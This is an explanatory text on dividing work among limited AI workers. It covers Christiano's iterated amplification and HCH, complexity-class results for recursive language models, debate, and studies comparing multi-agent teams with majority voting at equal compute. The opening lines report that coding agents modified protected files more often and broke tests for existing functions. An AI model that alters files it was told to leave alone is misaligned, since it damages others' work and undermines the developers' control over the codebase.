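With MiniMax-M3, the agents' pass rate rose by 22.5 points on tests for new functions but fell slightly on tests for existing ones. The developers traced the drop to agents changing protected files more often. An agent can complete its own part and still damage work that another part depends on, so the orchestrator also has to test the combined program.

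## What many limited workers can and cannot achieve together

Reading one contract is well within a subagent's limits. The harder case is a team whose task would take one person years, but whose workers each have only a day or a few thousand tokens. Extra workers help only if the task can be divided into parts that each of them can manage. Computer scientists have proved that every computation can be divided this way, given enough workers. Whether a task that depends on understanding can also be divided is a separate, open question.

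### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano described the limits of amplification in terms of which policies it can reach. A policy C is reachable from a policy A if the amplified agent A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is itself reachable from A. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing.

The policy between rounds of amplification can be weaker than A⁺. This matters if developers train a fast model to imitate A⁺ before they amplify again, because the copy is usually somewhat weaker. The definition has to allow for such steps explicitly, because amplifying A⁺ could in principle produce a worse agent than amplifying a weaker policy B.

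An obstruction divides all policies into a lower set 𝓛 and a higher set 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. For example, people who know no Finnish and have no books or outside contacts can't answer questions in Finnish, however many of them there are and however long they confer. If any policy can't be reached from the starting point, an obstruction exists, because the reachable policies can form 𝓛 and the rest 𝓗. Christiano wanted researchers to look for better procedures and for obstructions at the same time, until the two matched.

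### HCH, the limit of repeated amplification

Let H be a person with a fixed amount of time and every tool other than the base agent. ∅⁺ is what H can do alone, and ∅⁺⁺ is what H can do with help from people who each work alone. In the next round, those helpers get helpers too. If each person with helpers asks five questions, the process involves 1, 6, 31 and 156 people after one to four rounds, and about 24 trillion after 20.

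Under assumptions that Christiano considered simple, this sequence settles on a limiting policy very similar to HCH, or "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that gives exactly the answers the same person would give with access to the machine. Nobody could build HCH, but in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely. The limiting policy also helps in the search for obstructions, because amplification can't reach a policy that does something the limiting policy can't do.

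The definition is circular, and cousin_it, a commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, pointed out that many different machines probably satisfy it, some of them strange. If the person always passes the question on and repeats the reply, a machine that answers "yes" to everything fits the definition, and so does one that always answers "no". Building HCH up from ∅ avoids some of this ambiguity, because every answer then has to come from someone who worked without help.

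HCH also has two versions, which differ greatly in what they can compute. In weak HCH, a helper answers one question and disappears. In strong HCH, a person can return to the same helper later and send other people pointers to that helper.

### What a model that calls itself can compute

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied the same kind of tree with a language model in place of the person. Their model pauses whenever it delegates a subtask to a copy of itself, and continues when the answer comes back. The software keeps the contexts in a stack, and the model reads only the one on top.

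Let n be the length of the input, and let S(n) be the length of the longest context the model has to read, which must be at least n. By the main theorem, a model with unlimited recursion and contexts of length proportional to S(n) can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time exponential in S(n). A model with a single context that only grows would need an exponentially long context to do the same.

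A system that replaces old text with summaries can run as long as necessary, but its memory at any moment must fit in S(n) symbols. An ordinary computer with about that much memory could simulate it step by step. So no method confined to one context can solve a problem that needs more memory than S(n), and summarising already reaches this limit.

If S(n) may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the results match three standard complexity classes, which group problems by the resources they need as the input gets longer. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, PSPACE those solvable with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time. An ordinary chain of thought is limited to P and any single-context method to PSPACE, while deep recursion reaches EXPTIME.

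Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so recursion's advantage over an ordinary chain of thought is certain. They believe, but have not proved, that EXPTIME is also larger than PSPACE. The paper's abstract describes recursion as strictly more powerful than summarising, which in the polynomial case depends on that belief.

The advantage also needs very deep recursion. With one level, the main context can pass one worker's summary to the next, much like Ought's chain of people who leave notes. Yang and colleagues show that this is exactly as powerful as summarising, and that the same holds for any fixed number of levels. A computer can work through the tree of workers one branch at a time, storing only the contexts on the current branch. That argument still works if the number of levels grows polynomially with the input, because a polynomial number of polynomially long contexts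 fits into polynomial memory. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found at depths of one to three therefore can't come from the extra power in the theorem and must have practical causes, such as shorter contexts that the model reads more reliably.

### How the proof divides a computation

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a long tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move the head. With enough time and tape, a Turing machine can do any computation that an ordinary computer can.

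No worker could hold the whole tape, so each worker answers one small question about it. Suppose that a worker has to find out which symbol is in cell 40 after step 1,000:

1. The worker asks where the head was after step 999.
2. If the head was at another cell, step 1,000 did not change cell 40. The worker asks what cell 40 held after step 999 and returns the reply.
3. If the head was at cell 40, the worker asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head at that time, looks up the rule and returns the symbol that the rule writes.

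Other workers find the head's position and the machine's state in a similar way. Every chain of questions goes back through earlier steps to step 0, when the tape holds only the input. Each worker needs room for the input, a step number, a cell number and a few short answers. A 30-digit number can identify any step in a computation of 10³⁰ steps. The context has to grow only with the number of digits, so it can be exponentially shorter than the computation.

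Yang and colleagues give a second proof, which turns the computation into a game with two moves in each position. A worker receives one position and asks other workers who wins after each move. Some positions are won if either move leads to a win, and the rest only if both do. The worker needs to remember only the position and two one-word answers.

Organising the calls more cleverly would not let the method solve more problems, as long as the software's tools are not too powerful themselves. Only exponentially many different questions fit into S(n) symbols, so a computer could list them all in a table and fill in the answers in exponential time, starting with the questions that need no help.

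### What the theorem does not promise

The computation can take a lot of time and memory even though each worker's context is short. The workers in the first proof ask the same questions repeatedly, and the paper's bound on the number of calls grows as 4ᵀ for a computation of T steps. For 20 steps, the bound is about a trillion calls. The stack can also become as deep as the computation is long. If T is exponential in S(n), the bound on the running time is doubly exponential. Storing and reusing every answer would reduce the time to exponential, but the basic model has no such store, and the store itself could become exponentially large.

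Recursion also doesn't help with an input that is too long to read, because the theorem requires every context to be long enough for the input. The 200 contracts total 2 million tokens, so every context would have to be at least that long. Practical systems often delegate because the input is too long to read, so the theorem supports a different use of delegation from the one companies mostly sell.

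The analysis also assumes that each tool is a fixed function that keeps no memory between uses, and it counts everything the system stores for a worker towards the limit. It therefore does not cover a file that agents can write to and read later. With an unlimited file, a single worker who sees only a few symbols at a time could run any computation, as the head of a Turing machine does. In Christiano's scheme with a large shared memory, deep recursion is therefore a convenient way to organise the work, but not the only way to overcome the limits of a short context.

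The proof constructs a model that follows the rules without mistakes, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. A real model that makes exponentially many calls would need an extremely low error rate or a lot of voting.

### Logic puzzles and very small games of Go

Yang and colleagues tested recursive models on two tasks that people already know how to break down. The first was SAT, in which the model decides whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. One puzzle is about which of five scientists should join a project. Two of its conditions together require that Alice and Carol both join or both stay out, and two others require that exactly one of them joins, so there is no solution. The model tries letting Alice join, opens a new context for that case and gets the answer "No". It then tries leaving her out.

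The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on examples of this method. The examples had at most 30 conditions, and the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
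| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |

The small model clearly learned something that carries over to harder puzzles, though with 100 puzzles per level, the 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. The comparison is weak evidence about recursion because the other models were only prompted, while the recursive model was trained on worked solutions. A fairer test would have trained the same small model on the same solutions written out in one context.

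The Go experiment did make this comparison. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4 × 4 board could force a win. An exact solver produced the proofs, and the researchers trained three copies of a tiny model (3.18 million parameters), each on a different version of the proofs. In the first version, each proof was a single long text. The second, called PENCIL, kept one context but erased finished parts and left only their results. The third, the recursive version, gave every position its own context.

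| | One long text | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof right, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole proof right, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Longest context needed, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

This is better evidence for recursion, because the three models had the same size, training positions and number of training steps. The longer proofs used an average of 316 contexts each. If every context had the same independent chance of success, a score of 38.5% would imply a success rate of about 99.7% per context.

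The scores for whole proofs, however, are generous, because the model saw the correct proof up to each token it predicted, so one mistake could not cause another. The researchers also had the models write complete proofs on their own, for 256 positions of familiar length. The recursive model gave the right final answer with a valid proof 96.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for PENCIL and 81.6% for the model that wrote one long text. They do not report this test for the longer proofs, where mistakes would have had the most chance to spread.

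The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's main claim. Playing Go on boards of any size is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, but a 4 × 4 board has at most 43 million arrangements of stones, and an ordinary program can solve it exactly. PENCIL never needed more than 595 tokens, so it didn't run out of context. Recursion probably helped here because each small step was easier to learn.

### Earlier arguments about HCH

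*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had already used complexity classes for a similar purpose. It analysed a method in which two AI systems argue in turn before a human judge, and modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. If both sides argue as well as possible, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Under the same assumption about people, amplification can also settle at least every question in PSPACE, because a tree of polynomial depth can check every line of a debate.

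In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger listed what various proposals could solve and proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. In July of that year, he raised the result to EXPTIME in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The first result still holds because it was only a lower bound on what weak HCH can do. The later proof starts from a machine that stops after exponentially many steps. Each step's number has only polynomially many digits, so a person with polynomial time can write it down and ask about that step.

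Strong HCH can solve more problems because its messages can contain pointers. A short message can refer to a helper who refers to another helper, and so on, which lets a chain of people serve as a tape of any length. Hubinger showed that strong HCH can solve every problem that a computer can decide.

| How workers with polynomial time or context are organised | Problems they can solve |
|---|---|
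| One context that only grows | P |
| Summaries, or a fixed number of levels of recursion | PSPACE |
| A judge who hears a debate between two perfect players | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH or a recursive model, with unlimited depth | EXPTIME |
| Strong HCH, with pointers and unlimited depth | Every decidable problem |

The workers are about equally limited in every row, so the differences come from how much memory the whole process has and how deep it can go. The assumptions about memory and depth are also the least realistic. Nobody can run a tree of exponential depth, and a proof about an unlimited tree may have little bearing on the small part of it that a developer could run.

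Modelling a person as a polynomial-time algorithm is a loose analogy too. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, not how much of it a person can do. Addition is an easy problem in P, but no one could add a trillion numbers by hand. Most people could solve a SAT puzzle with four conditions, although SAT is not known to be in P. The approach still has supporters. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks when methods that use weaker overseers to supervise stronger AI systems have formal guarantees, and when such guarantees are impossible.

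### A function that only one person knows

Christiano gave an example of an obstacle that no amount of computation can remove. Suppose one person's brain stores a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a string's value is to read the string to that person at one bit per second and wait for the reply.

If the amplification procedure lasts a day, it can read out at most 86,400 bits, so it can learn values only for strings up to that length. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that depend only on these values. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gives another policy in 𝓛, because the base agent adds no values for longer strings and the person can't hear a longer string in the time available. Repeating the procedure therefore never produces a policy outside 𝓛. Making copies of the person doesn't help either, since each copy also has only a day.

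Limited workers can handle a long input together if they can compute the answer for the whole from answers for its parts. To determine whether a string of 200,000 bits contains an odd number of ones, three workers could each count the ones in one part, and a fourth could combine their answers. With a random function, knowing the values for the parts doesn't help the workers find the value for the whole.

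The theorem about recursive models doesn't apply here, because it covers only problems that some program can solve from the input. How much the obstruction matters depends on what the stored information is about. Christiano was mainly thinking of human values, which a person might need far longer than a day to work out. He argued that an agent could start without most of this knowledge and learn it later, if it understood simpler things, such as that people want to stay in control.

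### A textbook that none of its authors could understand

In Christiano's other example, the workers must write a very good textbook on general relativity. All the information is available, but no worker has time to absorb it, because each has one day and has never encountered calculus. The obvious methods need at least one person who understands the theory, and it may be impossible to teach it to any of these workers in a day. The workers would have to divide the understanding among themselves and still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem and offered no solution.

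The recursion theorem seems to provide one. If someone gave the workers a program that writes the textbook, they could run it by answering questions such as which symbol cell 4,012 held after step 88,000. A group can therefore eventually produce a textbook that none of its members understands.

But the workers would first need the program, and the theorem does not show how to find it. They could try every possible book of a given length, since there are only finitely many, but someone would then have to recognise a good one. No simple rule identifies a clear and correct explanation of relativity the way the rules of Go identify a winner. Like the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, the theorem is about executing a known procedure, while the textbook example is about finding a procedure or judging its results.

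The workers might be able to judge a book in small pieces, for instance by checking whether each line of a derivation follows from the one before. But Ought's participants often disagreed about single steps of much simpler arguments, and checking lines doesn't show whether the book introduces ideas in a sensible order. Christiano doubted that judging would be much easier than writing, because a group with a reliable way to evaluate arguments can use it to construct them.

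Thousands of engineers can build an aircraft that none of them understands completely, because each can rely on a short description of what the other parts do. A worker could likewise use the result of a calculation without knowing how to do it. But unlike the workers in the example, the engineers had years of training before they started and years to agree on how the parts fit together.

### Is there a threshold of generality?

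According to Cotra, Christiano's approach seems to need two assumptions to work. The first is that there is some threshold of general capability above which anyone could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and the ability to delegate to assistants of similar intelligence. The second is that at least some human experts are above this threshold. Cotra did not claim to have shown that these assumptions hold.

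The idea resembles the well-established fact that, given enough time and memory, all computers above a very low level of complexity can run the same programs. A person who can follow written rules with a pencil is also above that level, so nearly everyone would pass Cotra's threshold if it required only this. But people would also have to work out for themselves how to divide an unfamiliar problem, and the fact about computers is no evidence that they can.

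Chi Nguyen sets out the doubts in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020). There may be no universal method of reasoning, or HCH may not be able to carry it out. Some tasks may need one mind to go through all the relevant information, and Nguyen suggests that writing poetry or finding a mathematical proof may be hard to divide. Even if every task can be divided, each type may need its own method, and there may be too many types to prepare instructions for them all.

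Dividing a decision among many workers could lose what one person would learn by doing all the work. For example, someone choosing where to live could, with unlimited time, visit every neighbourhood in 300 cities. HCH could instead send a different copy of the person to each neighbourhood and compare their reports on safety, price and distance to work. For these criteria, the two methods should give much the same answer. But the person who makes all the visits may realise after the fiftieth that quiet streets matter more than any of these criteria. A copy who sees one neighbourhood has less chance to discover this, and the copy who reads the reports will learn it only if one of them mentions noise. HCH could make up for some of this loss by sending a second round of copies with better questions, but nobody has shown that this always makes up for all of it.

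*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes an argument by Wei Dai that HCH may be much better at some tasks than at others. For example, designing a more destructive weapon may be easier to break into parts than finding ways for people to cooperate. Such a process could be very powerful without being above any general threshold.

The history of science is some evidence for Cotra's view. People with limited lifetimes developed general relativity by building on each other's written work. But each of them had decades, so their success shows at most that a lifetime is enough. The threshold may depend on each worker's time as well as intelligence. The same physicist might be above it with a year per task but below it with an hour.

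For a language model, the corresponding limits are its context window and what it learned in training. Christiano's textbook would be a poor test of current models because their training data includes textbooks on relativity. A closer equivalent would be a subject that is absent from the training data and takes more text to explain than fits in the context window.

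## How the methods compare at equal cost

Anthropic's team of agents did far better than a single agent, but it also used nearly four times as many tokens, so its success does not show that the extra computation had to go to a team. The main ways to spend extra computation work quite differently:

| Method | What the extra computation buys | Order of work | What it requires | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
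| Longer thought | More tokens in one chain of reasoning | In sequence | A base agent that has the facts and can recognise a right answer | The thinker repeats a misreading or abandons a right answer |
| Tree search | Evaluations of more positions | Mostly in sequence, because earlier results guide later simulations | A simulator that gives the result of each move, and a value function to judge it | The search reinforces a mistake in the value function |
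| Delegation | Calls to copies of the agent | In parallel, if the subtasks are independent | A task that can be divided, and an agent that can divide it | Short reports leave out something important, and errors add up |
| Majority vote | Independent attempts at the whole task | In parallel | Answers that software can compare | The vote confirms an error that most attempts share |

The equal-cost studies below don't include tree search. They test language models on questions and practical tasks, most of which lack an exact simulator. For board games, Jones's exchange rate between search and training is more informative.

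### The simplest rival: a majority vote

A majority vote needs no orchestrator and no communication between agents. If a team of agents can't beat a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, the team gained nothing by communicating.

A vote picks the most common answer, so it can be right even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote over many attempts will almost always be right. But if 45% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong.

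Most tests contain some questions that a model usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of six out of every ten questions and a 30% chance on each of the other four, and that whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. It scores 60% on average with one attempt per question and 63% with a vote of five. With a very large number of votes, its answers become more consistent but its score falls back to 60%, because it gets all the easier questions right and all the others wrong.

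*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an extreme example. Five agents had to choose one of four candidates. Each agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate and only two of the six that favoured the right one. In the first round, 79% of the agents' answers named the wrong candidate. A vote of five was right 7.7% of the time and a vote of 30 was right 1.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

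When the agents could exchange messages, they used about as many tokens as the vote of 30 and were right 18.2% of the time, which was better than voting but still worse than guessing. The content of the messages may not have helped, because the agents scored 24.8% when the software replaced the messages with ones about other problems. A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. All the agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and agents running a stronger model might share evidence better. Still, if the divided evidence fits in one context window, putting it all there is the remedy that takes the least computation.

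### Why a single short run is an unfair baseline

Many studies of teams use a method called debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Unlike the debates that Irving, Christiano and Amodei analysed, these have no human judge. Five agents that debate for two rounds write ten answers. If the result is better than a single answer, the improvement may come from the communication or from the extra attempts.

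Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent samples cost as much as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the answers, since each of the K agents writes one in each of the T rounds. The second term counts the extra reading, since in every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest answers from the other K − 1 agents. Reading an answer takes less computation than producing a sample, because a sample includes both the prompt and the answer. r is the answer's share of the sample's tokens.

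With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate uses as much computation as 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 samples, so a fair test would compare it with a vote among 20 samples. A third round raises the total to 35 samples, or to about 53 if every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds.

Even a vote of five can be enough to beat it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

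| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.670 |
| Debate, five agents and two rounds | 0.715 |
| Majority vote of five | 0.747 |

Debate scored 4.5 percentage points higher than one run, but about three points lower than a vote over the answers its five agents wrote before reading each other's work. The debate had already produced those answers, so the system would have scored higher by taking the vote and skipping the discussion.

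Debate can lower accuracy in the same way as too much revision by a single agent. Reading the other answers corrects some wrong agents but misleads some right ones, so a group that starts accurate can get worse on average. The agents' answers also become more alike, so voting helps less. In a test on multiple-choice questions, debates ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A user who trusted unanimous answers would therefore be misled much more often by the debates.

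The choice of baseline matters in other studies too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected published results from nine of them. A team beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did no better than a group of independent samples. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, teams did 4.2 points worse on average. This average doesn't describe the whole field, because the studies were not a random selection and six of the nine were sceptical audits. The finding that comparison with a single run overstates the advantage of teams is more secure, because it depends only on how much repeated sampling adds.

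### One thinker with the team's whole budget

A single agent could also spend the team's budget on thinking for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared this with several kinds of team. They gave the single agent and each team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before its final answer. The members of a team had to share that budget.

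They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. The team produces M from C, so M can't contain more information about Y than C does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). Anyone who has C could also write M themselves and make the same prediction from it as the team would, so the lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M.

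This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook details in long texts, so a short, accurate summary may help them more than the full text. The argument also leaves out the work of reaching the answer. A chain of thought adds no information to a mathematics question, but it often helps a model solve it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise says that a similar theorem doesn't determine whether debate or voting is better at equal tokens, and that experiments are needed to find out.

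Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Team working in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
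| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela report that at 100 tokens the models produced no useful reasoning with any method. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average. Its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 points at 10,000, so the results do not show that debate is much worse at large budgets. There were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent instructed to analyse the question first.

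The models often stopped well below their token limits. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average when it worked alone and about 500 when it worked as a sequential team. The single agent therefore did better with about half the reasoning, although the token counts for Gemini are approximate. The lower rows of the table do not show what happens when a model actually uses 5,000 or 10,000 thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela also did not test a majority vote, since in the last column a judge picked one of the separate answers.

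They tested their assumption about context by damaging the text given to one model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the gap was smaller, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but when they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This suggests a team can help when the text is hard to interpret, but the experiment is weak evidence about long documents, which are usually intact.

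### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

The questions in these tests included all the information an agent would get. An agent that searches the web or edits files keeps learning new things as it works, so several agents can gather information in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied such tasks in 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models, one of six benchmarks and a way of organising the work.

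The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In a decentralised team, the agents debated. A hybrid team combined both arrangements. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the software simply joined their outputs.

| Benchmark | One agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
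|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The percentages in the last two columns are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

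The Minecraft tasks needed a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup took no time and every agent could see the inventory. The independent team did worst, scoring 17.0%.

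Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%), but this average is a poor guide to any particular task. On the financial tasks, the independent team, which had no coordination, improved on the single agent by 57% because its agents explored more between them. That was about 70% of the gain that the orchestrated team achieved.

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when a team will help. They concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stays the same. The idea is plausible, but the 45% figure is uncertain. It comes from dividing one regression coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The effect behind the threshold was also no longer statistically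 significant when the researchers accounted for the dependence between results on the same benchmark. The table shows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A team helped slightly on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and most of the gains below 45% were small.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. They estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of the tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which is about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The amplification figure did not help predict performance once the regression included the other measures. It also does not apply to majority voting, because the independent teams never voted.

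The full regression explained 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it had not seen (an R² of 0.373). A simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The regression was better at ranking the designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. But it predicted actual scores poorly on benchmarks that were not in its data.

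### A test with simulated customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in a new setting, customer service. A language model played customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In each of about 7,950 conversations, either a single agent or a team of three tried to help the customer while following the company's written policy. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent worked with the database and a third advised on the policy.

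The main analysis covered 12 combinations of model and company. On average, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44 points. The team did 13 and 22 points worse even in two combinations where the single agent scored 32.7% and 34.0%, scores at which the rule predicts that a team would help.

The team did worse than the single agent even though it typically wrote three to six times as many tokens. Yang and Shi set no limit for the single agent and limited the team to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation. About three quarters of the team's average loss came from conversations in which it ran out of tokens. Without a limit, the team still did 10 points worse in one of the two cases. In the other, it matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

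However, the team had a serious defect in that its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi later fixed this in a small trial, where the share rose to 13 out of 18, but they did not repeat the main test. The results are therefore good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against better-designed ones. They also depend somewhat on the simulated customer. In one combination, the single agent scored 42.7% and the team scored about the same, but the team did 10 points better when a different model played the customer.

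Yang and Shi could not determine whether a team's gain over a single agent shrinks as the single agent gets better. They point out that a bad run by the single agent lowers its measured score and inflates the team's apparent gain, so a plot of gain against that score will slope downwards even if ability makes no difference. To avoid this, they estimated each model's ability from its results with the other two companies. The slope was still negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

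### A result in favour of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (May 2026). They compared voting with debate and mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer the question, then the copies in the next layer each read all these answers and write improved ones. After one or more such layers, a final copy writes the answer. They tried 34 configurations on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.

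A single answer from Llama 3.1 70B was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best vote reached 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture 71.4%. Voting levelled off at about ten samples, but the mixture kept improving up to the largest size tested, with five models and four layers.

The 2.7-point advantage over voting is small, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The difference may be more precise than that because the methods answered the same questions, but Wunderlich and colleagues do not give an interval for it. They also chose each method's best configuration by its score on these same questions. Voting has only one setting to vary, the number of samples, while debate and mixture-of-agents have two, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck. But mixture-of-agents also did well in several neighbouring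 configurations and on a second benchmark, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

The choice of base agent affected scores much more than the choice of method. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, every method stayed below 53%, even when it used more computation than a single answer from the 70B model. In the mixture with five models and four layers, replacing only the final copy with the 8B model lowered the score from 71.4% to 69.6%. Replacing all the other copies and keeping the 70B model at the end lowered it to 52.9%, so a strong final model could not make up for weak earlier outputs.

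Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer, and mixture-of-agents when it is larger. They did not test reasoning models, which already use much of their computation to revise their own work, so it is unclear whether a mixture would help a current model as much as it helped the models they tested.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the task, the resource they tried to hold equal and the method they compared teams with:

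| Study | Task | What the researchers matched or limited | Rival to the team | Result for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | MMLU-Pro, small model | All tokens, read and written | Majority vote | Debate about equal, mixture worse |
| Tran and Kiela | Questions that link several facts | Maximum thinking tokens | One agent that thinks for longer | Mostly equal or worse |
| Kim and colleagues | Six kinds of practical task | Maximum steps and average reasoning tokens | One agent | From much better to much worse |
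| Yang and Shi | Customer service | Tokens written, with a limit for the team only | One agent | Mostly much worse |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, large model | Estimated processor time | Majority vote | Slightly better |

Differences between tasks explain much of the variation within Kim and colleagues' results, and probably much of the difference between studies. Financial research has parts that separate agents can investigate at the same time. In a conversation with one customer, one agent has to do all the talking, and the others can only add steps in between. When a question links four facts, each step depends on the one before, so a team mostly adds the risk of losing information in messages between agents.

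Two studies disagree even though both used MMLU-Pro, so task type can't explain the difference. In his own experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting at equal tokens (interval 2.8 to 11.8). Debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting, but 250 questions are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The studies may disagree partly because he used the 8B model and a mixture with two layers, while Wunderlich and colleagues got their best result from the 70B model with four. A larger model may be better at recognising the best of several answers.

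The comparison probably also depends on which resource is measured. Processors can read many tokens at once but have to write them one after another, so reading takes much less time per token. In the example with five agents and two rounds, half of the debate's tokens came from reading other agents' answers. If those tokens were left out, the debate would be equivalent to 10 samples instead of 20. Methods in which agents read a lot therefore compare better with voting when processor time is measured than when all tokens are counted. Both measures are valid, but a developer who pays per token and one who owns the processors may reach different conclusions.

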